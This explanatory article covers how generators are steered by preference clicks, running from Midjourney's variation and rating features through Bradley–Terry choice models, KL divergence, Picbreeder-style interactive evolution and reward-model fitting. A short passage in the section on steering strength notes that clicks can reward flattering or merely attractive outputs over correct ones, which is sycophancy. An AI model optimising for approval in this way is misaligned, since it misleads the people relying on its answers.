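# Steering a generator by repeated choice: what AI systems learn from people's preference clicks

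## What happens when a person keeps choosing among a machine's outputs?

In steering by repeated choice, a person directs a program that produces images, text or designs by picking from several outputs instead of describing the wanted result in full. Each pick affects what the program produces next. Image generators offer this openly. Chat assistants offer a version of it when they show two answers side by side or put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a single answer, and developers use these choices as training data.

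Midjourney, a company whose program turns written prompts into pictures, provides a simple case. Someone types "a cat in a field of poppies" and four images appear, with buttons below them labelled V1 to V4. According to Midjourney's help page *Variations*, pressing a button produces new versions of the corresponding image. If the person likes the third cat and presses V3, four more cats appear, all related to the third, and they can click again.

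The *generator* is the program, *variants* are the outputs that appear together, and K is the number of variants, here four. A *preference click* is the recorded choice, and a *round* is one pass of generating, showing, choosing and updating. K differs between products and even between versions of one product. Adobe's *Generate images from text descriptions* lists four variants for its Firefly Image 3 and Image 4 models and a single image for Firefly Image 5. With a single image, there is nothing to compare, so the click can only record a yes or a no. Midjourney also collects clicks of this kind. When it opened an early version of its V8 model for testing, it asked people to mark their images "I like this image" or "I don't like this image", and said in its *V8 Alpha* announcement that this was the best way to help improve the model.

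The four cats differ, although the prompt is the same, because each picture starts from different random static. Android Authority, a technology site, explains that the program gradually cleans up this static until it matches the prompt. It helps to think of a generator as a *distribution*, meaning everything the program could produce for a prompt and the chance of each output. For the poppy field, nearly all the outputs might be photographic cats in daylight, with one in ten thousand a cat in the style of a woodcut. A person who wants the woodcut can keep generating pictures until one appears, or can try to make woodcuts more likely.

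### Where the click acts

Some clicks select an output without changing the generator. Midjourney's grid also has buttons labelled U1 to U4. The U stands for "upscale", but since version 5 these buttons only separate the chosen image from the other three, according to Midjourney's *Upscalers*, and they use no computing time. The user still benefits, because the best of four images is usually better than one taken at random. But even pressing U3 a thousand times doesn't change the distribution of images the generator draws from for the next prompt.

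The V buttons do more, because the chosen image becomes the starting point for the next variants. A user can ask for subtle changes, which keep the overall picture and alter small areas, or strong ones, which keep the main theme and alter much of the rest. Repeating this over many rounds amounts to breeding images, and the results can end up very different from the first grid. But the program stays fixed, so another person who later types the original prompt draws from the original distribution.

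A click can also help change the generator's *weights*, the internal numbers that are set during training and determine the distribution. The generator learns only when its weights change. Before a new version comes out, Midjourney may show users pairs of images and ask which one they find more appealing, to help "fine-tune and calibrate the new model" (*Complete Tasks*). Before the first such round for V8, Midjourney warned participants in *V8 Rating Party!* that it had deliberately made the images plain or even bad so that its system could learn what the community wanted.

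Learning of this kind is slow and collective. A new set of variants arrives almost at once, whereas Midjourney's *Update on V8 Development* gave one to three weeks for the training run behind the next version. Prompts leave most of a picture unspecified. According to Midjourney, as reported by the AI news site The Decoder, the program fills those gaps with defaults that generally reflect the combined preferences and biases of its community. One person's clicks are a small part of that combination, so the defaults they get reflect everybody's taste along with their own.

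Midjourney has not made public how it turns ratings into new weights. The *Midjourney Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gave the company zero points both for disclosing what product data it trains on and for disclosing the stages of its model development. The company's statements establish that it gathers comparisons to tune a model, but not how much any comparison counts.

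A click can end up training a model even when the button is labelled for another purpose. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using the Midjourney prompt "butterfly going to the bathroom". Midjourney shows four images, the user upscales one, and only upscaled images enter JourneyDB, a dataset of Midjourney pictures. Anyone who trains a generator on JourneyDB is therefore training it on users' picks. The user only meant to keep a picture, and the click changed no weights at the time, but months later it may help shape a different company's model. Keeping only the chosen outputs and training the next version of a generator on them is called *curation*.

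### A model of taste in between

In the cases so far, a person's clicks steer the generator directly. A program can also use clicks to estimate what the person likes, and then use that estimate to steer the generator.

In Midjourney's Style Creator, the user clicks on sample images whose look they like. The tool uses both the picks and the images passed over to build a style code, a short string that the user can add to any later prompt. Early rounds look nearly random. Most styles settle after 5 to 10 rounds and change little after the fifteenth, according to Midjourney's *Style Creator*. The company's personalization profiles use the same idea with more clicks. When Midjourney rebuilt the feature, its *Profiles and Moodboards* put the minimum at 40 ratings, described a profile as fairly stable by 200, and predicted some further improvement at 2,000. For an earlier version, Midjourney's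 *Personalization* documents a dial from 0 to 1,000 that sets how much the profile affects an image. A user can turn the dial down or borrow another user's profile, which suggests that the clicks don't change the generator itself.

An estimate of people's taste can also be used simply to choose among items. Ferbach and colleagues give the example of LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of images, some of them synthetic, chosen by a program trained on people's ratings of other pictures. An estimate can also be used to change a model's weights, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for training chat assistants on preferences.

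So "it has learned what I like" can describe several different things. If the pictures improve over an evening, the cause may be a good starting image, a better style code, or luck with the random noise, and the user can't tell which from the screen. The difference shows up afterwards, because a starting image affects only one session, a profile carries over to one person's later sessions, and new weights change the model for everyone who uses it.

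### Rewards and the odds of a click

To compare these arrangements, researchers use people's clicks to assign each output a number called a *reward*, written r, chosen so that differences in reward predict which output people pick. A reward is inferred from choices, not observed directly, much as a chess rating is inferred from the results of games.

One way to build a reward is to score an output's features. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes each output by a list of features, such as colour and sharpness for an image or tone and topic for a text, and the user by a matching list of how much each feature appeals to them. The reward is high when the output's features match the user's preferences.

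The *Bradley–Terry rule* connects rewards to clicks. For two variants A and B, it sets

chance of choosing A = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)),

where e is about 2.718. Suppose A has a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. Then e^r(A) is 2.718 and e^r(B) is 1, and the chance of choosing A is 2.718 / 3.718, or 73%. Rewards of 11 and 10 give the same answer, because only the gap matters. With no gap the choice is a coin toss. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

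Under the rule, a person who prefers A to B by a gap of 1 still clicks B 27% of the time. People get distracted, their moods shift, and a pool of clicks includes people who disagree. A single click is therefore weak evidence about which variant is better. Taking the majority of three independent comparisons of the same pair would raise the chance of a correct verdict from 73% to about 82%.

The *Luce rule* extends this to K variants. Each variant's chance of being chosen is its e^r divided by the sum of e^r over all the variants on the screen. If one of four cats has a reward of 1 and the other three have a reward of 0, the best cat's chance is 2.718 / 5.718, or about 48%. That is nearly double the 25% of a random pick, but the person still clicks one of the other three more than half the time. When K is 2, the Luce rule is the same as the Bradley–Terry rule.

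Some papers multiply every reward by a number for how sharply people choose. In the version that Wei and colleagues use, when two outputs' rewards differ by 1, a person picks the one with the higher reward 73% of the time if the sharpness is 1 and 95% of the time if it is 3. A wide gap in rewards with careless clicking can therefore produce the same record as a narrow gap with careful clicking, so rewards have no natural unit.

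Both rules simplify how people choose, and one of the simplifications can fail on a grid of images. Under the Luce rule, the odds between two variants do not depend on what else is on the screen. If a person likes a woodcut and a photograph equally, each wins half the time. When a near-copy of the photograph is added, the rule gives the woodcut only a third of the choices. A real person who wants a woodcut half the time would presumably still pick it about half the time and split the rest between the two photographs. Four variants from one prompt are often near-copies, so the rule is least reliable on a common kind of screen. Both rules also assume that rewards stay fixed while the person keeps choosing. Wei and colleagues instead model a user's taste as drifting toward whatever the generator has been showing. For most purposes, researchers accept the simplifications because the rules are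 easy to fit to data and give definite predictions.

A *reward model* is a program trained on clicks to predict the reward of outputs that no person has judged. Training adjusts the program until the rewards it assigns make the recorded choices likely under one of these rules. It can then score a million images overnight, but its scores can be wrong, especially for images unlike any that people compared.

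*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far training has moved a generator's distribution of outputs from the old one. It is the average, over the outputs of the new distribution, of the logarithm of each output's new chance divided by its old chance. Natural logarithms give the answer in nats, and logarithms to base 2 give it in bits. If a generator draws half its cats by day and half by night, and training leaves this split unchanged, the divergence is 0. If training raises the share of night scenes to 90%, the divergence is 0.37 nats, or 0.53 bits. If only night scenes remain, it is 0.69 nats, or exactly 1 bit.

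A move of one bit may be just what people asked for, or it may be damage. Developers watch the size of the move because a generator far from its starting point produces outputs unlike the ones people chose between, and the reward model was trained on those choices. In the form of RLHF that Ferbach and colleagues write down, training maximises the expected reward minus a multiple of the KL divergence from the original generator, so moving further away helps only if the added reward exceeds the added penalty.

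### How hard, and toward what

How strongly choice can steer a generator depends on how many variants a person sees, how far apart their rewards lie, and where the click acts. People can only click on what appears on the screen, so their clicks can't favour an output that the generator never produces. Ferbach and colleagues show that if a developer trains the next version only on picks from sets of four, no output can become more than four times as common in a single round, because at best it wins every set in which it appears. The one-in-ten-thousand woodcut would therefore need at least seven rounds to dominate the poppy field pictures, and many more if people make mistakes as often as the Luce rule implies. But the changes multiply from round to round, so a modest lean in people's clicks can grow into a large change.

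Repeated choice can also steer a generator toward whatever earns the click, even when that differs from what the person wants. In the second rating round for V8, Midjourney hoped to improve how the model renders text inside images. For one day it showed pairs made from prompts that asked for text, and Midjourney's *V8 Rating Party! (Round 2)* told participants to select the image they found "more beautiful". A poster with handsome lettering and a misspelt word could well beat a plain poster with correct spelling, and Midjourney would then record a misspelling as a success. The company also offers a free hour of fast image generation to each of the day's top 2,000 raters, which gives people a reason to click quickly.

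Midjourney does not disclose what it does with the ratings, so it may well correct for both effects. But the difficulty does not depend on one company's instructions, because a click records which variant the person chose but not why. When people rate answers to questions, a thumbs-up for a correct answer looks the same in the data as a thumbs-up for one that flatters the reader (a fault known as sycophancy).

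## How far can choosing steer a generator that does not learn?

Midjourney's V buttons make four variations of an image the user chooses. This is a form of *interactive evolutionary computation*, a family of methods decades older than today's image generators. A person chooses which outputs become parents, and the program generates new outputs from them. The generator's rules stay fixed, so any improvement must come from the person's choices.

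### Breeding pictures

The program draws each picture from a compact recipe, which is a list of numbers or a formula. In the first round it makes recipes at random and shows the resulting pictures. The person selects one or more of them as parents. The program then copies the parents' recipes with small random changes (*mutation*) and, in many systems, combines parts of two parents' recipes (*recombination*). The new recipes produce the next set of pictures, and the person picks again, without ever having to look at a recipe.

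The biologist Richard Dawkins gave the first well-known example in his 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker*. His program drew *biomorphs*, small branching figures whose genes set the number and angles of the branches. He picked a figure, the program mutated its genes, and after enough repetitions the figures looked like insects. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001), a survey of about 250 papers, traces the research of the 1990s back to this program.

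In 1991 the computer artist Karl Sims bred pictures from formulas. Each formula computes the colour of every pixel from the pixel's position, and adding a time variable turns the picture into a film. Mutation can make a formula longer, so the pictures can gain structure that nobody planned, whereas mutating a fixed list of numbers, as in the biomorphs, can only adjust a plan that the programmer drew up beforehand.

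Picbreeder, a website that opened in August 2007, let anyone breed pictures in this way. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) describes a screen of 15 variants, from which the user selects between 1 and 14 as parents. Each recipe is a small network of functions, such as sine waves and bell curves, that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. Mutation changes the strength of the connections and sometimes adds a function, so pictures start simple and become more elaborate. By August 2010, the site had over 500 registered users and more than 7,500 published images, the result of over 155,000 selections. Stanley, one of the site's makers, reports in *The Picbreeder Experiment* that after seven years it had almost 10,000 images and over 1,000 users.

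Users bred 88.1% of these images from published ones rather than from random recipes. This is called *branching*, and it leaves the original available to everyone else. On average, users took a published image through about 20 rounds in a single session, but the average image had 151 rounds behind it, spread over about ten earlier series. One user needed 40 rounds to breed a landscape from scratch. Another, who branched from an existing landscape and inherited its shoreline and skyline, needed 14 to reach a new one.

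Pooling many people's choices into one decision works less well. The Living Image Project, an earlier website, waited for 300 votes before each new round. After 14 months and 8,346 votes, it had completed 25 rounds, and voters who wanted different things had no way to coordinate. Branching removes this conflict because two people who disagree about a picture can each develop their own version of it.

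On Picbreeder, however, Secretan and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.088) between the number of rounds of choosing behind an image and its average rating, so the figures don't show that more choosing makes better pictures. Much of the collection also came from a few users. One had published over 2,500 images, about a third of the total, and the ten most prolific had published over half of the top-rated images.

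### Choosing with a target in mind

Stanley found one of the site's best-known pictures, a car, by accident. He had opened somebody else's alien face to breed more alien faces. The eyes sank from round to round and turned into wheels. He points out that he would never have started from the alien if he had wanted a car.

*On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (Woolley and Stanley, 2011) tested whether this was more than an anecdote by trying to breed six pictures again that people had originally bred on Picbreeder. The experiment used the site's own software but replaced the human chooser with a program that favoured the variants most closely matching the target picture. Each target got 20 runs of up to 30,000 rounds, with 150 variants per round instead of 15.

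The runs reproduced the simplest target, an image from Picbreeder's first round, 14 times out of 20, and a crescent 11 times. They reproduced an eye once, after 4,840 rounds, whereas the person who first bred it needed 12. They never reproduced a warped pattern, a butterfly or a skull, although Picbreeder's users had bred the skull in only 74 rounds. Even the successes were clumsy, since the new recipes for the simplest image used 19.5 functions on average, compared with 6 in the original.

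Woolley and Stanley attribute the failures to having a target. The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, so a chooser who wants a skull rejects them and loses the structure from which the skull later developed. The scoring program seems not to be the cause, because 19 of 20 runs succeeded when the researchers supplied the right network for the simplest picture and left only the connection strengths to find. They argue that a more precise measure of resemblance would make the search less likely to succeed, because it would eliminate the doughnut sooner.

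The comparison is uneven because nobody on Picbreeder had set out to find that skull. The site succeeded by producing a picture worth keeping, whereas each run had to reproduce one picture fixed in advance, which is harder however the choices are made. Woolley and Stanley nearly concede this when they suggest judging such systems by whether they keep producing interesting pictures rather than by whether they can repeat one. The experiment also involved no people. Woolley and Stanley say that users who arrive with a goal often find Picbreeder frustrating, but they didn't compare people with and without a goal.

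The results do fit a more modest claim, that picking the picture most like the goal works well when the goal is a few adjustments away, and badly when reaching it means passing through pictures that don't resemble it. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues more generally that the more ambitious an objective is, the less a searcher learns from measuring closeness to it. Someone who wants a darker sky behind the cat can pick the darkest sky each time. If they want a picture far from anything on the first grid, they may do better to keep whatever looks promising and save the side branches.

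### The arithmetic of a pick

A pick from four variants has four possible results, so it carries at most 2 bits of information (the logarithm of 4 to base 2). Twenty such picks carry at most 40 bits, enough to single out one of about a trillion possibilities. They carry less if the choices are predictable, for example if the person always picks the sharpest image.

Forty bits is still very little compared with the 4.8 million bits needed to specify, pixel by pixel, a 500 by 400 image with 24 bits of colour per pixel. The generator and chance therefore supply nearly everything on the screen, and the person contributes a few dozen bits of direction.

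A separate calculation gives how far picking moves the distribution of outputs. Suppose the person always keeps the variant with the highest reward, a procedure known as best-of-K. Let u be the share of the generator's outputs that rank below a given output by reward. That output is picked only if the other K − 1 variants all rank below it, which happens with probability u^(K−1), and it can occupy any of the K places. Picking therefore multiplies its chance by K × u^(K−1). With four variants, the very best outputs become four times as common, and an output in the middle of the ranking becomes half as common.

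The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the winners. Among winners ln u averages −1/K, so the result is

ln K − (K − 1)/K.

For K = 4 this is 1.386 − 0.75, or 0.64 nats, which is 0.92 bits.

The KL divergence is 0.92 bits, although the click carried 2, because it measures only what shows in the kept outputs by themselves. Someone who sees the chosen cat next to the three rejected ones can tell that it is the best of the four. A random pick would be the best only a quarter of the time, so this information is worth 2 bits. Without the rejected cats, the viewer learns only that the chosen one is fairly good, which is also true of many unselected cats. In the extreme case, a person who picks one of four cats at random still leaves a record of 2 bits per click, but the cats they keep have the same distribution as before, so the divergence is 0.

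*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, gives only an upper limit on the divergence. In its counterexample, the generator has two equally likely outputs, say a cat by day and a cat by night. If the person prefers night, the best of four is a night scene 15 times in 16, so the true divergence is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. With a thousand variants the formula gives 5.9 nats, but the true figure can't exceed 0.69, the value when every chosen image is a night cat. The formula is nearly exact when each output is so rare that a set hardly ever contains the same one twice, as with detailed images.

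The same paper shows that the variant chosen from K options beats a fresh output from the generator at most K/(K + 1) of the time. For example, if someone picks the best of four cats, a fifth cat has a one in five chance of being better, so the chosen cat is better 80% of the time.

| Variants shown (K) | Most a pick can carry | Most that picking the best moves the distribution | Most often the pick beats a fresh output |
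|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.28 bits | 67% |
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.92 bits | 80% |
| 15 | 3.9 bits | 2.6 bits | 94% |
| 100 | 6.6 bits | 5.2 bits | 99% |

These figures are upper limits for a chooser who never errs, and people who choose as the Luce rule describes fall well short of them. The returns also shrink quickly. Raising the last figure from 80% to 99% takes 100 variants instead of 4, which means looking at 25 times as many pictures. Large sets therefore suit an automatic scorer better than a person, who gains more by picking from small sets many times, provided that each pick changes what comes next.

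### Picking a path through a text

Language models suit steering by choice because they write a text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text so far. In Loom, an interface that a writer known as Janus built for OpenAI's GPT-3, the user sets the number and length of the model's continuations, reads them and picks one. The program adds that passage to the text, and the model continues from there. Loom keeps the rejected continuations in a tree, so the user can go back and try another.

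The variety comes from the model's own randomness rather than from mutation. Each chosen passage becomes part of the model's prompt, so every pick changes the odds of everything that follows, even though the weights stay the same. A user who keeps picking the driest of four sentences will tend to get drier sentences.

A reader's time is better spent choosing often as the text is written than choosing once at the end. Suppose someone wants a 2,000-word essay. They could read four complete essays and keep one, which takes 8,000 words of reading and provides at most 2 bits of information. If they instead chose among four continuations every 50 words, they would read the same amount but make 40 choices, which provide up to 80 bits. Beirami and colleagues note a similar saving for automatic scorers, which can get comparable results from about a tenth as many variants when they choose block by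 block. However, a person who judges 50 words at a time can't see whether the argument will hold together 1,000 words later.

An OpenAI model called code-davinci-002 wrote the essay *language ex machina*, starting from little more than a heading, while a person chose among its continuations on Loom and made occasional small edits. That person warns that not everything in the essay is true and that most of its links lead nowhere. The choices and light editing therefore produced a whole essay but did not make it factually reliable. It is hard to say how much the choices contributed, because there is no version written without them to compare.

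### Breeding inside an image model

Many image models compute each picture from a list of numbers. The *latent space* is the space of all such lists. Lists that lie close together usually give similar pictures, which makes them good recipes for breeding. Mutation changes some of the numbers slightly, and recombination takes some from each parent. Picbreeder's users had to search a space that Stanley calls "desolate", where random recipes look like nothing in particular. In a well-trained image model, almost any list gives a presentable picture, so the person starts much further along.

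Hall and Yaman (2024), in *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space*, tested whether choosing still helps from such a start. They trained a generator on 81,444 artworks and described each new picture by 100 latent numbers. In each of 25 rounds, five people scored 15 pictures from 1 to 10, and a picture's average score set its chance of becoming a parent. These ratings served the same purpose as preference clicks. When two pictures were too alike, the program replaced one with a new random picture. For comparison, the researchers ran the same procedure with an automatic aesthetic score in place of the five people.

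Afterwards, 31 new judges compared ten of the best pictures from each procedure with random pictures from the untouched generator. They preferred the human-guided pictures 60% of the time. They preferred the automatically guided ones 49% of the time, which is no better than chance, even though the automatic score had risen over the rounds.

Sixty per cent is a modest result given that five people scored 375 pictures each. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, it corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.4. Differences in taste probably explain part of the small effect. One rater sometimes gave a 1 to a picture that another gave a 10, and the judges were a separate group. Pictures chosen by averaging five people's scores may please someone else only slightly. The human-guided procedure also ran only once, and its mutation step used the automatic score to improve pictures, so the result doesn't isolate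 the effect of human choice. Still, it suggests that people supplied something the automatic score lacked.

### How long people keep choosing

Twenty-five rounds is long for this kind of work. Takagi calls fatigue the biggest remaining problem in the field and puts the usual maximum at 10 or 20 rounds. People tire from keeping up with the computer, and the screen limits how many variants they can compare at once. Sounds and films are harder to compare, because people must judge what they are hearing or watching against what they remember. On Picbreeder, only about 2% of the top-rated images came from 20 rounds or fewer. The rest took more, which was possible because branching divided the rounds among several users.

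In experiments that Takagi surveys, people also tired less when they rated on a coarse scale of, say, five or seven steps than on one of a hundred. Coarse ratings slow the search, but in simulations this mattered only after several tens or hundreds of rounds, and by then most people have stopped. Speeding up the search was less successful at reducing fatigue. One method found good solutions faster on standard test problems but did not significantly reduce fatigue in people who used it to draw faces.

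Quiroz, Louis and colleagues cut the number of choices further in *Interactive Genetic Algorithms for User Interface Layouts*. Their program bred control panels for a naval combat game. Once every few rounds, it showed the user nine panels and asked only for the best and the worst. Each answer carries at most 6.2 bits, since there are 72 ways to pick a best and a worst from nine. The program used the answer to score the other panels, assuming that those like the best deserve a high score and those like the worst a low one. Half of each panel's score came from written design rules, such as strong contrast between buttons and background.

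In a preliminary study, three users could still steer the designs toward their own preferences, but three people are too few to show how much control they lost. In the group's earlier simulations, longer gaps between questions made the scores noisier. The program has to guess more when users click less, and some systems go further by training a model to predict the clicks.

### What choosing cannot reach

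Even a tireless chooser could select only from what the generator can produce. Pfeiffer, an early website for collective breeding, received over 68,000 contributions from users on every continent, but it bred only snowflakes because its recipes could not describe anything else.

Picbreeder's recipes have no such limit in principle, since a large enough network can describe any image. But the average published picture used only about 50 functions and 147 connections, and Secretan and colleagues think that the nuance of traditional art may need networks orders of magnitude more complex. Some pictures that the recipes can describe can therefore take more rounds of choosing than people are willing to sit through.

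A modern image generator can produce far more, but rarity causes a similar problem. Picking out the one-in-ten-thousand woodcut cat takes 13.3 bits of information, which seven choices among four images could supply if every screen divided the remaining possibilities evenly. But the generator fills its screens from its usual distribution, and twenty screens of four random cats have only a 0.8% chance of containing a woodcut. The person can still work toward one if some of the other cats look slightly more like prints than the rest, by breeding from those. Otherwise, another twenty screens will bring better photographs of cats but almost certainly no woodcut.

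## How does a program learn a person's taste from clicks?

A reward model fitted to a person's past clicks lets a program search for the woodcut cat among far more pictures than the person could look at, whereas bare selection can only sort the variants on the screen. If one picture in ten thousand is a woodcut, a batch of 30,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. The model can score the whole batch overnight, and the program can show the person the highest-scoring pictures in the morning.

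### Fitting a reward to clicks

The simplest reward model gives each feature of a picture a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a program measures two features of the poppy-field cats, brightness and detail, each from 0 to 1. Then

r = (brightness weight × brightness) + (detail weight × detail).

Learning the person's taste means finding the two weights. A positive brightness weight means the person tends to prefer brighter pictures, and a negative one darker pictures.

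For any choice of weights, the Bradley–Terry rule gives a predicted chance, p, for each click on record. The product of these chances is the *likelihood*, the probability of the whole record if the weights were right. Fitting means adjusting the weights until the likelihood is as high as possible. Programs usually work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

log-likelihood = sum over clicks of ln [ e^r(chosen) / (e^r(chosen) + e^r(rejected)) ].

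The gradient is the direction in which the weights must move to raise this sum fastest. It takes one line:

gradient = sum over clicks of (1 − p) × (features of the chosen picture − features of the rejected one).

Each click shifts the model's weights toward the features that the chosen picture had more of. The shift is large if the model gave that click a low probability, and close to zero if it predicted the click with near certainty.

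In the example below, both weights start at 0, so the model gives each of the two options a 50% chance of being chosen. After each click, the program adds that click's term of the gradient to the weights. "Bright" and "detailed" stand for 1, and "dark" and "plain" stand for 0.

| Click | Chosen | Rejected | Predicted chance of this click | Brightness weight afterwards | Detail weight afterwards |
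|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dark, detailed | bright, plain | 50% | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | dark, detailed | dark, plain | 62% | −0.50 | 0.88 |
| 3 | bright, detailed | dark, detailed | 38% | 0.12 | 0.88 |

After the first click, the weights describe someone who likes dark pictures, although the person may have chosen the picture only for its detail. The cats in the second pair are equally dark, so only the detail weight moves. The third click goes against the model's prediction, and the brightness weight turns slightly positive. The person has never compared a bright, detailed cat with a dark, plain one, but the model now predicts that they would choose the bright, detailed one 73% of the time.

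Real programs go over the record many times. With only three clicks, the weights can keep growing without ever settling, because weights of 1 and 2 already favour the chosen cat every time, and weights of 10 and 20 give each choice a higher probability. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard remedy, subtracting a penalty that grows with the square of the weights. This amounts to assuming that a person's taste is mild unless the clicks indicate otherwise. If the penalty is half the sum of the squares, the weights in the example settle at 0.11 and 0.69.

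Real systems also use more features, and those features are harder to name. Schacht and colleagues use 768 numbers from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, and fit a weight to each. Large reward models replace the weighted sum with a neural network, but they are commonly trained to increase the same likelihood.

### Choosing the next question

After the first click in the example, the model gave a bright, detailed cat and a dark, plain one the same reward, so it predicted that the person was equally likely to choose either. The person might have had a strong preference, but no click had tested it. Equal rewards can mean either that the person is indifferent or that the program lacks evidence, so programs that choose their own questions also compute how uncertain each reward is.

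*Preferential Bayesian optimisation* uses this uncertainty to find a person's favourite output in few comparisons. The program typically assumes that similar outputs have similar rewards. It estimates a reward for every possible output, with a margin of uncertainty that is narrow near outputs the person has compared and wide far from them. It then shows the person outputs that could be the best.

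One common rule is to add the margin to the estimate and show the option with the highest sum. Suppose cat A has an estimated reward of 1.0 with a margin of 0.2, cat B has 0.6 with a margin of 0.8, and cat C has −1.0 with a margin of 0.8. The sums are 1.2, 1.4 and −0.2, so the program shows B next, perhaps beside the current favourite, A. If B loses, its estimate falls, its margin shrinks, and the program tries another cat. C's estimate is as uncertain as B's, but even if it were too low by the full margin, C's reward would be only −0.2.

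Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, list photography, typography and data visualisation among the method's uses, but note that it usually needs a fixed set of continuous settings. It therefore suits someone adjusting the contrast of a finished photograph better than someone who hasn't decided what the picture should show.

If the aim is to predict the person's taste in general, a question about C may be worth a click after all. *Optimal experimental design* is the branch of statistics that deals with getting the most accurate estimates from a limited number of measurements, and here each measurement is a click. When two pictures differ in one feature, the information that a click gives about that feature's weight is

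p × (1 − p) × (difference in the feature)².

A click gives the most information when the choice is hard to predict and the pictures' features differ widely. Schacht and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the expected squared error of the fitted weights is at most a constant times the inverse of the total information, so more informative questions lower this bound. They can't know each variant's chance of winning before anyone has clicked, so they treat all the variants on a screen as equally likely to win. The information then depends only on how widely the variants' features are spread, so a program can plan every question in advance.

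A program can sometimes learn more by varying two features at once than by varying one at a time. Suppose it has two questions for learning the two weights in the cat example. It could vary only brightness in the first and only detail in the second. Or it could pair a bright, detailed cat with a dark, plain one, and then a bright, plain cat with a dark, detailed one. If the person is about equally likely to choose either cat in every pair, the second plan gives twice as much information about each weight, because each click depends on both weights and the two clicks together separate their effects.

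Schacht and colleagues compared planned questions with random ones, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini in place of people. It received a style such as "cyberpunk" and repeatedly chose the best match among four images. After 300 choices per style, the reward model fitted to planned questions predicted 60.4% of new choices, compared with 51.1% for the one fitted to random questions and 25% for blind guessing. With fewer choices, accuracy stayed near 60% for planned questions but fell for random ones.

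Planning helped overall but did worse in three of the ten styles, by 23 percentage points for forests. Each method also seems to have been tested on its own kind of question, and choices between widely spaced images may be easier to predict. A language model given a one-line style description probably chooses more consistently than a person. The paper's only human evidence is a set of sample images from a preliminary trial with a participant who liked green landscapes.

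### Borrowing other people's clicks

Few people would make 300 choices before using a product. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) asked for eight, which take two or three minutes, and supplemented them with other people's judgements. They first had 20 people judge the same 600 pairs of phone screens designed by language models, for a total of 12,000 judgements. On average, two participants agreed on 62% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

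Much of this disagreement seems to come from taste rather than carelessness. When thirteen participants later explained their choices on the most divisive pairs, they kept 93% of them, though seeing their earlier choices probably made them more consistent. Some liked dark screens and others light ones. Even two people who wanted plenty of images could disagree about whether readability mattered more than polish.

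The program describes a newcomer as a blend of the earlier participants, who all start with equal shares. After each click, it uses Bayes' rule to update the blend, multiplying each participant's share by the chance that this participant would have made the same choice, then rescaling the shares to add up to 1. Suppose the only earlier participants are Ann, who would choose the dark screen 90% of the time, and Ben, who would choose it 10% of the time. If the newcomer picks the dark screen, Ann's share rises from 50% to 90%.

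The program asks the question that should most reduce its uncertainty about the blend. For Ann and Ben, the dark-screen question reduces it by 0.53 bits on average. If Ann and Ben would each choose the dark screen half the time, the newcomer's click would be just as hard to predict, but it would not reduce the uncertainty, because either answer would fit Ann and Ben equally well. A question whose answer is hard to predict is therefore useful only if people with different tastes would answer it differently.

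In tests that treated each of the 20 participants in turn as the newcomer, the program predicted 61.12% of choices before the newcomer had clicked and 62.05% after eight clicks, so almost all of its accuracy came from other people's taste. Asking another participant at random would be roughly as accurate as the program was after eight clicks.

A second study gave a more favourable result. Twelve new users each answered eight questions and described their taste in writing. For each request, a language model generated 16 screens from the written description, and the reward model picked one. Its picks won 60% of their comparisons with the alternatives, compared with 51% for another AI model that picked from the same 16 screens by reading the user's description. Peng and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the eight clicks. But they did not test a version that used the earlier participants'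 judgements and ignored the new users' clicks, and their offline figures suggest that it would have done nearly as well.

### Asking about one feature at a time

Wen and colleagues' system learns more from each click by attaching it to a named feature. Someone who types "an app icon for hiking" sees pictures of a mountain, a backpack, boots and a trail, and picks one as the main element. A language model proposes questions and estimates how likely each answer is. For each question, the program multiplies the uncertainty of the answer by the importance of the feature, then asks the question with the highest product. Broad matters such as style therefore tend to come before details such as the material of a side table. The program adds the answers to a written list of requirements, which the user can correct, and turns the list into a prompt.

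In a study with 128 people, half used this system and half wrote their own prompts. Those who answered the system's questions rated how well their images matched their intentions at 21.8 out of 28, compared with 18.2 for the others. The two groups' reported workloads didn't differ significantly. Some people said the questions brought up details they hadn't thought of, so answering them partly shaped the preferences the program was meant to learn.

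The study shows that asking people questions helps, but it doesn't show that the choice of questions matters much. Wen and colleagues' benchmark with simulated users is a better test of that choice, because it compares their system with a language model that asked questions without the calculation. On professional design tasks, one measure of similarity to the target image was 0.613 with the calculation and 0.596 without it, a difference well within the margin of error.

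### Clicks combined with edits

Designers face a related problem when a program generates screens for an app's users on demand, because they can't check every screen beforehand. *GUIDE* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that learns a designer's idea of what fits the app. Twelve practitioners each designed four new screens for each of two apps, such as a profile page for a fitness app. For every screen, the tool generated eight variants, and the participant picked one and edited it.

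The tool's reward model stores the app's style as a point in a space of visual features and gives screens near that point a higher score. The point starts at the average of the app's existing screens. After a pick, the model can move the point toward the chosen variant and away from the average of the rejected ones. Once the designer has finished picking, the system generates eight screens for each request and shows the one with the highest score.

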